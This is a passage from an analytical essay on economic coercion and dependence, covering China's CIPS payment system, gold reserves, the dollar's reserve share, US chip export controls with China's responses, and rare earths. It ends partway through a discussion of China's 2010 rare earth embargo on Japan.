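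INSTEX announced its first transaction, a shipment of medical goods, in March 2020. No other is publicly known, and its shareholders wound it up in 2023. The scheme concentrated on food and medicine, which American sanctions already largely exempted. Europe was also buying little from Iran, so there were few import payments to match against exports. Companies that sold to both Iran and the United States stood to lose far more in the American market than they could earn in Iran. INSTEX gave them a way to be paid but did not protect them from that loss.

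### CIPS: banks connected and money moved

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which clears and settles payments in yuan, is the most substantial of the substitutes. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, launched it in October 2015 with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants. By the end of August 2026, it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, and about 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions were making payments through it (People's Daily Online, 2026). The number of banks is larger because participants also act for other banks.

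These counts include every bank that could use CIPS, however rarely it does, so the value of payments is a better measure of use. Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán*, citing Bloomberg calculations, puts that value at 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Growth had slowed from 43 percent in 2024 to 3 percent in 2025. Dariusz Kowalczyk, a strategist at the bank BBVA, attributed the slowdown partly to the exceptional year before it, and thought CIPS might already have won most of the customers who were easy to reach.

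The total value of CIPS payments is several times China's annual trade in goods, so much of it must be financial transfers. HK01's *人民幣跨境支付系統再擴張 覆蓋全球192個國家及地區* reports 5.23 million payments worth 120.3 trillion yuan in the first seven months of 2026, an average of nearly $3.5 million each. At that pace CIPS would handle about 9 million payments in a year, compared with the 6.5 billion messages SWIFT carried in 2016. One payment can take several messages, and many SWIFT messages concern other business, but these differences cannot explain a gap of several hundred to one.

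The yuan's share of payments in SWIFT's data peaked at 4 percent in 2023 and has since fallen to 3 percent, according to the economist Prasad (2026). These data omit payments made outside SWIFT. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding 2026) reports a claim by Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, that the share is 6 to 7 percent once CIPS and transactions inside banks are included. The true share is probably above 3 percent, but Pan's comparison is fair only if it also includes dollar payments made outside SWIFT.

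CIPS also still relies on SWIFT. According to analysts at the French bank Natixis, cited by etnet (2026), direct participants can make payments in CIPS themselves, while indirect participants have to send their instructions to a direct participant through SWIFT. Nearly nine in ten participants are indirect. Cutting an indirect participant off from SWIFT would therefore cut it off from CIPS too, unless a direct participant gave it another way to send instructions. SWIFT also keeps a record of the instructions, so the panopticon effect remains.

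The number of direct participants is therefore the best single measure of CIPS's independence. It more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, and rules in force since February 2026 make it easier for foreign banks to join directly, because they no longer have to keep their funds with a bank in mainland China. According to Business Standard's *How China's CIPS could gain from Iran war and challenge dollar grip*, the new rules also open CIPS to currencies other than the yuan. But recent direct participants include First Abu Dhabi Bank and Singapore's United Overseas Bank, which need dollars for the rest of their business, so they have good reason to turn away customers under American sanctions, whichever messaging system a payment uses.

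CIPS settlement activity rose by more than a third in the days around the outbreak of the 2026 war in the Middle East, according to the ECB. Ships reportedly paid in yuan through CIPS, or in crypto-assets, to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The Natixis analysts doubt that evasion of sanctions on Iran explains most of the growth, because yuan payments also rose on SWIFT, which bars the sanctioned banks. They point instead to China's own trade and investment, since the yuan's share of the country's cross-border payments had reached a record 56 percent. Their explanation fits most of the flow but does not rule out a small amount of sanctioned trade within it.

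CIPS comes closest to passing Tan's test because banks in many unsanctioned countries have joined it. Sanctions explain its origin less well, since China wanted wider use of the yuan for its own reasons and launched CIPS years before its own banks faced anything like Russia's treatment. As with Urenco, coercion seems to have brought customers to a project that already existed. Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered, considers the steady rise in participants perhaps more important than the annual value, since payments can move to CIPS quickly when needed. On that view, CIPS already improves its members' outside option, even if they hardly use it. But as Tan also notes, it exposes them to China, which has the same two powers over CIPS that the United States has over dollar clearing.

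### Do sanctions drive central banks into gold?

Reserves are the foreign assets a central bank holds to support its currency and pay for imports in a crisis. The 2022 freeze was a reminder that a foreign government can block them, though not gold that a central bank keeps in its own vault.

Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell, in *Gold as International Reserves* (2023), tested whether sanctions lead central banks to hold more gold. They compared the share of gold in many countries' reserves over several decades with economic conditions and with sanctions imposed by the main issuers of reserve currencies (the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan). Countries under financial sanctions held a larger share of their reserves in gold, and there was some evidence that the effect was stronger when several issuers acted together. This makes sense, because a state sanctioned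 only by the United States can still move into euros or yen.

Daniel McDowell's *Bucking the Buck* (2023) combines cross-country data with case studies of countries such as Russia and Turkey. He argues that sanctions make the dollar politically risky for targets and for governments that think they may be next, and that both respond with anti-dollar policies such as buying gold or settling trade in other currencies. He distinguishes these policies from their results, which are often modest.

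Governments do not impose sanctions at random, so neither work can treat them as random. Sanctioned states also tend to have security conflicts and currency crises, which are reasons to hold gold even without sanctions. Russia mines a lot of gold, so its central bank could buy it at home for roubles. Few heavily sanctioned countries have large reserves, so a handful of them could account for much of the statistical link between sanctions and gold.

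Gold purchases since 2022 show how much motives other than avoiding sanctions matter. Central banks bought over 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025, according to the ECB. China has bought more than 350 tonnes since the invasion of Ukraine, Poland 320, Turkey 220 and India 130. Poland, the largest buyer in 2025, is an American ally under no financial sanctions. The ECB finds that the larger buyers tend to be in regions with a higher risk of external conflict, and Poland is close to Russia. Some countries have also begun to use their gold. Turkey sold or lent about 130 tonnes after the Middle East war broke out, to defend its currency and pay for energy, and Russia has reportedly sold some to fund its war.

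Gold's share of reserves exaggerates the shift because the price has risen so much. Digital Watch's *ECB says gold now exceeds US Treasuries in official reserves* reports that gold made up 27 percent of official reserves at the end of 2025, against 22 percent for US government bonds, after its price rose about 30 percent in 2024 and 60 percent in 2025. Bertaut, von Beschwitz and Curcuru (2025), in *The International Role of the U.S. Dollar*, calculate that the gold price had risen by over 200 percent since 2015, while the quantity held by central banks had grown by less than 10 percent. They also cite Weiss's finding that countries adding gold generally did not reduce their dollar reserves, except for China, Russia and Turkey. All three have had serious disputes with Washington, which fits McDowell's argument quite well.

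### How far the dollar has slipped

The International Monetary Fund compiles the main data on reserve currencies from voluntary, confidential reports by 149 economies. The dollar's share of reserves excluding gold fell from 71 percent in early 1999 to 56.7 percent at the end of June 2026. Most of that fall came before the freeze of Russia's reserves. Bertaut and colleagues give 58 percent for both 2022 and 2024, and conclude that the sanctions on Russia had not led to a notable move out of dollars.

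*The Stealth Erosion of Dollar Dominance* (Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell, 2022) found that about a quarter of the long-term shift out of dollar reserves went into the yuan and three quarters into the currencies of smaller countries. These include Australia and Canada, which both joined the sanctions on Russia, so their currencies offer little protection to a government that fears similar sanctions. Diversification and better returns explain such purchases more easily than fear of sanctions does.

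Exchange rates also change the dollar's share of reserves. Suppose a central bank holds $60 in dollar assets and $40 in euro assets. If the euro rises by 10 percent, the euro assets become worth $44 and the dollar share falls from 60 to 57.7 percent without any sales. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, attribute the drop in the second quarter of 2025 to this effect. In the second quarter of 2026, by contrast, central banks kept their dollar holdings at about $7.5 trillion and added almost $100 billion in euro assets, mostly through purchases, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf*. Because the EU also froze Russian reserves, buying euros protects against trouble in American policy more than against sanctions in general.

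The dollar is just as strong in other uses. Every currency trade involves two currencies, so currencies' shares of trading add up to 200 percent.

| Measure | Dollar | Yuan | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reserves, June 2026 | 56.7% | 2.1% | Dollar slightly below its 2022 share |
| Currency trades, April 2025 | 89.2% | almost 9% | Both up by a point or two since 2022 |
| Payments through SWIFT, December 2025 | 50.5% | 2.7% | Dollar up in recent years, yuan below its 2023 peak |

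The payment figures come from Anews' *US dollars share of global reserves shrinks amid policy uncertainty* (2026).

The total can stay stable even if the states most likely to face sanctions reduce their holdings. Because the reports are confidential, the published data do not show which countries changed their holdings. Bertaut and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Weiss that countries with some military ties to the United States hold about three quarters of foreign governments' safe American assets. If the remaining countries sold a tenth of their holdings, the total would fall by about 2.5 percent.

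Official reserves also exclude many of the foreign assets that governments own. Brad Setser and Alex Etra point out in *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that China's state banks now have almost as many foreign assets as its central bank, and that Japan's public pension fund has $986 billion abroad, against $1.1 trillion in official reserves. They argue that governments have moved dollars into these institutions rather than given them up. A state bank's dollars are no safer from American sanctions than a central bank's, so this shift does little to reduce dependence.

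### Why the hub persists

Some of the dollar's appeal has little to do with payment networks. Correa, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the size of the American economy, the depth of its financial markets and confidence in its institutions. They work for the Federal Reserve, as do Bertaut and colleagues, but trading and payment data from other organisations support their account. A central bank that needs to raise $20 billion in a day can sell US government bonds with little effect on the price. Over $28 trillion of these bonds were outstanding in 2025, compared with about $700 billion of the EU's joint debt.

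A state that wants to move its reserves out of dollars also has few alternatives. The euro, the yen and the pound belong to governments that joined the sanctions on Russia. China restricts the movement of money across its border, which limits the renminbi's use as a reserve in a crisis, and foreign investors have relatively little confidence in China's institutions. The BRICS group of emerging economies has no common currency, and India said around the group's September 2026 summit that no proposal for one was under consideration.

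The United States also gives friendly states a reason to keep using the dollar. The Federal Reserve lends dollars to selected foreign central banks in a crisis through swap lines. Their use peaked at $585 billion in the 2008–2009 financial crisis and $450 billion in 2020, while similar lines in other currencies saw little use. The European Central Bank opened its own lending facility to central banks worldwide in February 2026. The bank grants access by default but can refuse it on grounds that include international sanctions.

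## Chip export controls and China's response

The Chinese government can tell Chinese companies which chips to buy, whereas it can't make foreign banks use CIPS, its cross-border payment system. But the chips are difficult to make. The United States has restricted sales of chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese firms since 2018, long enough to see how a large, rich target responds. Chinese firms have replaced many of their American suppliers. Since 2025 their government has also turned away chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell, although Chinese companies wanted them.

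### The American record since 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. Its best-known tool is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled American goods or technology without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The rules also cover foreign firms, such as a foundry in Taiwan, that use American components, manufacturing equipment or software.

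| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | Barred American firms from supplying the telecommunications company ZTE, which had broken a settlement over sales to Iran. Lifted the ban in July. |
| October 2018 | Put the memory maker Jinhua on the Entity List, then charged it with stealing trade secrets from Micron |
| May 2019 | Put Huawei on the list for violating sanctions on Iran |
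| May 2020 | Required licences for chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American tools |
| December 2020 | Put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the list over alleged military ties |
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips, and the tools for making advanced chips, for the whole of China |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules |
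| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with the 2023 rules |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case licensing of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

ZTE is the clearest case of a target giving in. It stopped its main operations within weeks, because it could not build phones or network equipment without American chips. The American government wanted a $1 billion fine, a new board and outside compliance monitors, all of which ZTE could deliver.

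The controls since 2022 make no comparable demand. They aim to keep China behind in a technology, so China cannot get them lifted by changing some particular behaviour. It therefore makes more sense to measure how far the controls have held China back, and how far they have pushed it to manage without American suppliers, than to ask whether it has complied. The Trump administration has blurred the distinction between controls that make demands and controls that don't by treating chips as something to trade. Its decision to allow H200 sales followed trade negotiations with Beijing, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

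Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that they know gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 760 H200s. The rule also covers chips already installed, so a data centre that later takes on such a customer needs American permission.

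Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need licences, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited the remote-access rentals, which surprised companies that had gone ahead with them after taking legal advice. European utilities faced a similar change in 1978, when the United States attached new conditions to uranium contracts they had already signed.

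China has retaliated too. Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures against the November rule. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 Chinese firms to its list of military companies, and two weeks later Beijing restricted dozens of American companies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling lists*. China has also restricted rare earth exports.

### What happened to suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied what happens when the United States adds a Chinese company to an export control list. They collected by hand the names of 732 Chinese organisations added to three BIS lists and matched them with a database of supplier relationships. They compared American firms that had a listed customer with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

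American suppliers stopped selling to the listed Chinese firms, as the law required. They also ended relationships with other Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than the comparison firms did, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. An exporter can be liable if its customer resells to a listed firm, so avoiding Chinese customers in general is safer. A Chinese company that Washington never accused could therefore lose its American supplier and have to find another, which means the hub state itself caused some of the decoupling.

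The suppliers did not replace the lost business at home or in allied countries within three years. Their shares fell 2.5 percent, relative to what the market would predict, in the 20 days after an announcement. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the 156 in the stock-price sample lost about $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell 8.6 percent and employment fell 6.6 percent, though they did not significantly cut investment in plant and equipment.

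The listed Chinese firms did better at finding substitutes. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers barely changed. Revenue rose at foreign companies that already sold to them, especially those in countries allied with the United States. Before the Dutch government stepped in, Chinese firms bought more lithography machines from ASML while American equipment makers were shut out. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that Chinese firms may have adjusted faster because the state coordinates large parts of the economy.

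But the number of suppliers does not reflect the quality of what they supply. A listed firm that replaces an American chip supplier with one whose chips are half as fast has as many suppliers as before. The database also relies partly on company filings and announcements, and listed firms have good reason not to disclose who still sells to them. The data run to 2023, so they capture little of the period after October 2022, when the controls began to cover all of China.

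The damage to American firms affects how long the hub state will want to keep the controls. *Back & Forth 5*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), replies to Marco Macchiavelli, who worked on the supplier study. It accepts that controls reduce sales but argues that the larger danger is foreign competitors filling the gap, which would help China reach the frontier sooner. Its remedy is to bring allies into the controls. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence of harm so far. That is compatible with the losses in the supplier study, since a firm can lose revenue and keep funding research, at least for a few years.

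### Whether Chinese firms did more research

The best-designed study of China's response, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a US rule from 2007, before the chip controls. The rule required licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses when the exporter knew they were going to the Chinese military. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed covering 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after consultation. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped goods.

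Affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell in value by 89.5 percent of their earlier average. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other countries made up only part of the loss. The firms then raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent, and the increases grew over time. Their Chinese suppliers of the restricted products responded more narrowly, more than quadrupling their patent applications related to those products. Suppliers that had struggled to compete with American goods now had customers who could not buy those goods.

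BIS chose the 18 dropped categories mainly on the basis of military usefulness, but it also considered whether other countries sold the item. Firms that imported the most militarily useful goods may have received more help from a government that was already building up its armed forces. The response came mainly from firms the state did not own, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Most of the goods were also easier to copy than today's AI chips.

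Studies of the Entity List itself disagree.

- *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raised research intensity by 16.58 percent in the following year among Chinese manufacturers traded on the stock market.
- *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* finds that listing raised both research spending and patent applications among companies on the mainland's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. The increase came mostly from firms under strong competition or with high costs.
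- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending or intensity.
- Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling?*, find that American restrictions reduced the number and quality of the targeted firms' patents, mainly because the firms collaborated less with American inventors. Firms that already had many patents, or worked in fields where China was close to the American level, suffered less.

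Some of this disagreement comes from the measures that studies use. Research intensity is usually research spending divided by sales, so it rises when sales fall if spending stays the same. If a company keeps spending 10 million yuan on research while its sales fall from 100 million to 90 million, its research intensity rises from 10 to 11.1 percent. Patent counts are also a poor guide because Chinese officials have long rewarded firms for filing patents. And Huawei, the most important company on the list, has no publicly traded shares, so studies that use only stock-market companies leave it out.

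A listed firm could also spend more and achieve less because it is repeating work that it used to buy or share. That would explain why some studies find more spending while another finds worse patents, but it would not explain Hayakawa and Yang's findings. The 2007 study makes a good case that controls can stimulate research. For the controls on AI chips, these studies leave the size and even the direction of the effect uncertain, and none of them measures how close Chinese chips come to American ones.

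### The H20 and the fear of a remote shutdown

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules. It had much less processing power than the company's best chips, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained AI models. In April 2025 the American government required a licence for it, and in July it relented. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States was offering China its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials, who were trying to avoid that kind of dependence, reportedly found this insulting.

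On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in its H20 chip and to hand over supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that lets an outsider watch or control it. To justify its concern, the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features and that American AI experts had described the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely as mature.

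Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers or hostile governments would find and use them. He was addressing Washington as much as Beijing. The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and nobody has since shown that the H20 had one.

In August 2025 Chinese officials pressed companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, and asked some of them to justify their orders. Nvidia told suppliers to suspend work on the chip. In September China's internet regulator told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, when Washington was issuing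 licences again. Uncertainty over the 15 percent payment to the American government may explain some of the fall, but buyers had placed large orders and most never came through.

The security complaint may have been partly a pretext. Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and a warning about backdoors gave them a reason that was hard to argue with. Officials had also been discouraging H20 purchases before July. But the American proposals were real, and a government that expects conflict with the United States has reason to worry about American hardware in its data centres. American politicians and researchers were openly discussing a remote shutdown, which was enough to worry Chinese regulators even without proof that Nvidia had built one. Some proposals for enforcing an AI treaty would rely on similar features.

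### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, was among the proposals the regulator had in mind. Smugglers were buying advanced chips legally in one country and moving them to China, and the bill would make chipmakers check where their products were. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow checks through data centre inspections, company declarations, or signals from the chips.

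The last method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer, provided that it can prove its identity. This would be enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but it would not reveal who was using the chip.

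In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them. His account is the only evidence of that conversation, and Nvidia did not comment. But at the end of the month the company announced that it would require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for American audits.

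Nvidia's location software does not contradict what the company told Chinese regulators in 2025, because a location report is not a backdoor and the software does not turn chips off. A Chinese buyer would still find the old denial less reassuring now, because Nvidia rejected outside control and then accepted a form of outside monitoring under American pressure. In the terms of weaponized interdependence, Nvidia is adding a panopticon effect to a product that already had a chokepoint effect.

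Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which is aimed at allied toolmakers such as ASML. The Match Act would now require permission to service restricted machines in China instead of banning the servicing.

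Momentum for tougher export controls on China grew after media reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The timing was partly accidental, though the bills were already in the Senate's version of the defense bill.

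### The H200: permission from Washington, refusal from Beijing

The H200 is much better than the H20, especially for training models. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and BIS issued the rule in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the United States. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

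Beijing then required its own approval, and it let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. American licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). CNA reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each and, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

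On November 17 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. It gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes several pressures by then: the scandal over Huang, the new rule on data centres abroad, and growing American scrutiny of sales to China. Beijing's reluctance had already limited what Nvidia could expect to earn.

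Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with eight of the banned Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. Companies would not have paid triple for H200s if a domestic chip did the same work at a normal price. The Chinese government restricted imports to make companies less dependent on the United States, and accepted that some of them would have less computing power as a result.

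In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could apply for limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips to train models, but should use Chinese processors first for inference (running models that are already trained). Inference is easier to move to a different chip because a developer can adapt a finished model once, while training uses thousands of chips together and relies more on Nvidia's software. Beijing seems to be reducing its dependence on American chips for work that Chinese chips can do well enough, and rationing them for the rest.

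### What China's chipmakers produce

Huawei's Ascend line is the main domestic alternative, and estimates of its output differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The market research firm IDC later estimated that Huawei shipped about 800,000 AI cards in China in 2025.

Kessler, who was defending the controls, described what Huawei could manufacture, while IDC counted cards delivered, some of which contained foreign silicon. Before TSMC stopped supplying them in late 2024, companies acting for Huawei had obtained a large stock of Ascend processors, perhaps more than two million, from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Huawei also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it. Stockpiles can keep shipments above production for a year or two, so shipments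 are a poor guide to the output China can sustain. Press reports in September 2025 described a plan to make about 600,000 of Huawei's leading 910C chips in 2026, around double the 2025 figure.

SMIC makes most of the processors made in China. In August 2023, Huawei surprised American officials by launching a phone with a chip from SMIC's 7-nanometre process. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC prints the finest patterns in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce defects. According to press reports in early 2025, about 40 percent of Ascend 910C chips worked, twice the share of a year earlier. SMIC can raise that share and add production lines with the tools it has, but moving to much finer circuits without EUV is harder and more expensive.

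Memory may be the tighter limit. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has lagged several years behind SK Hynix in the stacked memory that AI chips need, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use memory of its own design. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine, which produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took far longer than either date would allow to turn a prototype into a machine that a factory could use every day.

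Estimates of the domestic share of China's AI chip purchases vary widely. IDC put it at about 41 percent of the cards shipped in 2025, with Nvidia at about 55 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang was describing current sales of restricted products, and he wanted Washington to relax the controls. IDC's figures cover the whole year and include H20s delivered before the April ban. Neither estimate includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

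Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise without any increase in their output. Suppose Chinese buyers take 3 million foreign chips and 1 million domestic ones, a domestic share of 25 percent. If foreign deliveries fall to 1 million and domestic output stays the same, the domestic share doubles to 50 percent, even though buyers get half as many chips.

### Whether the controls caused it

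China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2018 ban on ZTE. In 2014 the government published a plan for it and set up a national investment fund, and a year later its Made in China 2025 programme aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the fund's $47.5 billion round in May 2024 as the third such round of state investment in a decade. Even without American controls, China would very probably have subsidised SMIC, Huawei and their suppliers.

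China's subsidies had not produced customers for its domestic chipmakers. Factories in China, many of them foreign-owned, made only about a sixth of the chips the country used in 2020, well short of the government's target. Internet companies that could buy from Nvidia had no commercial reason to switch to slower chips and rewrite their software. The American controls removed that choice, first for blacklisted firms and after 2022 for everyone. Domestic suppliers gained buyers who would tolerate faults, report them and pay for the next version. Something similar happened with uranium enrichment in the 1970s, when American policy drove buyers to European plants that governments had already decided to build.

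Supporters of the controls can point to what China still lacks. SMIC, its best chipmaker, works without EUV machines, Chinese companies pay large premiums for an Nvidia chip two generations old, and Chinese buyers order millions of weaker American cards when the rules allow. The 2020 restriction on foreign foundries cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei depended on intermediaries and a stockpile to keep up its AI business. China would have more computing power today if it could buy freely. It might also have better factories, because SMIC could have ordered the best machines.

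Critics can point to Chinese chipmakers' new customers. Listed firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and after the 2007 rule, Chinese makers of restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents. Huawei now sells AI chips in large numbers to companies that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. These sales fund further development, which subsidies alone had not achieved.

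The two accounts can both be right because they concern different quantities and different periods. Controls can reduce the computing power China has this year while raising the share of it that China makes itself. No study has established whether the domestic industry will eventually be larger or better than it would have been without controls, because researchers cannot observe what would have happened if China had kept buying from Nvidia.

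The loosening of export controls in 2025 and 2026 partly tests whether shortage alone pushed China towards its own chips. If it had, permission to buy American chips should have reversed the trend. Private companies did order American chips again, but the Chinese government stopped most of these purchases. Tan counts a change as decoupling if it outlasts the measure that caused it, and Beijing's policy comes closer to meeting that standard than Chinese companies' preferences do.

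The loosening of US controls is a weak test of Beijing's motives because it was never dependable. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025, allowed it in July, allowed the H200 in December and was preparing tighter laws within a year. A Chinese official deciding whether to rely on American chips in 2026 had to consider that the current rule might be reversed. China's chip fund predates these changes, so it cannot explain why Beijing became willing to leave its companies short of computing power. A better explanation is that China had been cut off before and, by 2025, had its own chips to fall back on.

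## Rare earths: Japan's diversification and China's counter-controls

China is the target state in the chip trade but the hub state in rare earths. These 17 metallic elements go into magnets, lasers and jet engines, and China refines most of the world's supply. In 2010 it reportedly stopped shipping them to Japan, which has been developing other sources since. In 2025 it restricted exports to every country during a tariff fight with the United States, and Washington made concessions within months.

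### A hub made of refineries

Rare earths are not especially rare, but they are hard to separate from one another, which can take hundreds of chemical stages, and hard to make into pure metal and magnets. Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, reports that China mined about 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025. China has a far higher share of the later steps, with about 91 percent of separation and metal production and 94 percent of the most common type of rare earth magnet. A country that opens a mine therefore still depends on China unless it also builds plants for those later steps.

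The "heavy" rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, are the hardest to replace. Adding a little dysprosium helps a magnet keep its magnetism at the high temperatures in electric car motors and missile guidance systems. Before 2025, hardly anyone outside China produced dysprosium commercially.

China can also discourage competitors without cutting off anyone's supply. The government sets quotas for mining and separation, and when it raised them in 2023 and 2024, prices fell and foreign projects became harder to finance. Chinese magnet makers can reclaim the 13 percent value-added tax on their exports, but foreign companies that buy rare earths in China have to pay it.

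### How complete was the 2010 embargo?

On September 7, 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Japan arrested the captain, and Japanese buyers soon reported that they could not get rare earths out of China. At the time, Japan relied on China for nearly 90 percent of its rare earth imports, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023).

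Japan released the captain later that month. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) says the stoppage lasted nearly two months, so it continued well after his release. The Chinese government never acknowledged an embargo, and the article *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* questions whether there was one.

Prices also suggest that the embargo was not the only thing restricting supply. Dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, long after the reported stoppage had ended. China was limiting exports to all countries through quotas and duties, which the World Trade Organization later ruled illegal after a complaint by the United States, the EU and Japan. Gholz and Hughes, in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, chose the 2010 episode because it looked like a best case for effective sanctions, but found that market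 adjustments kept the cost to Japan low.

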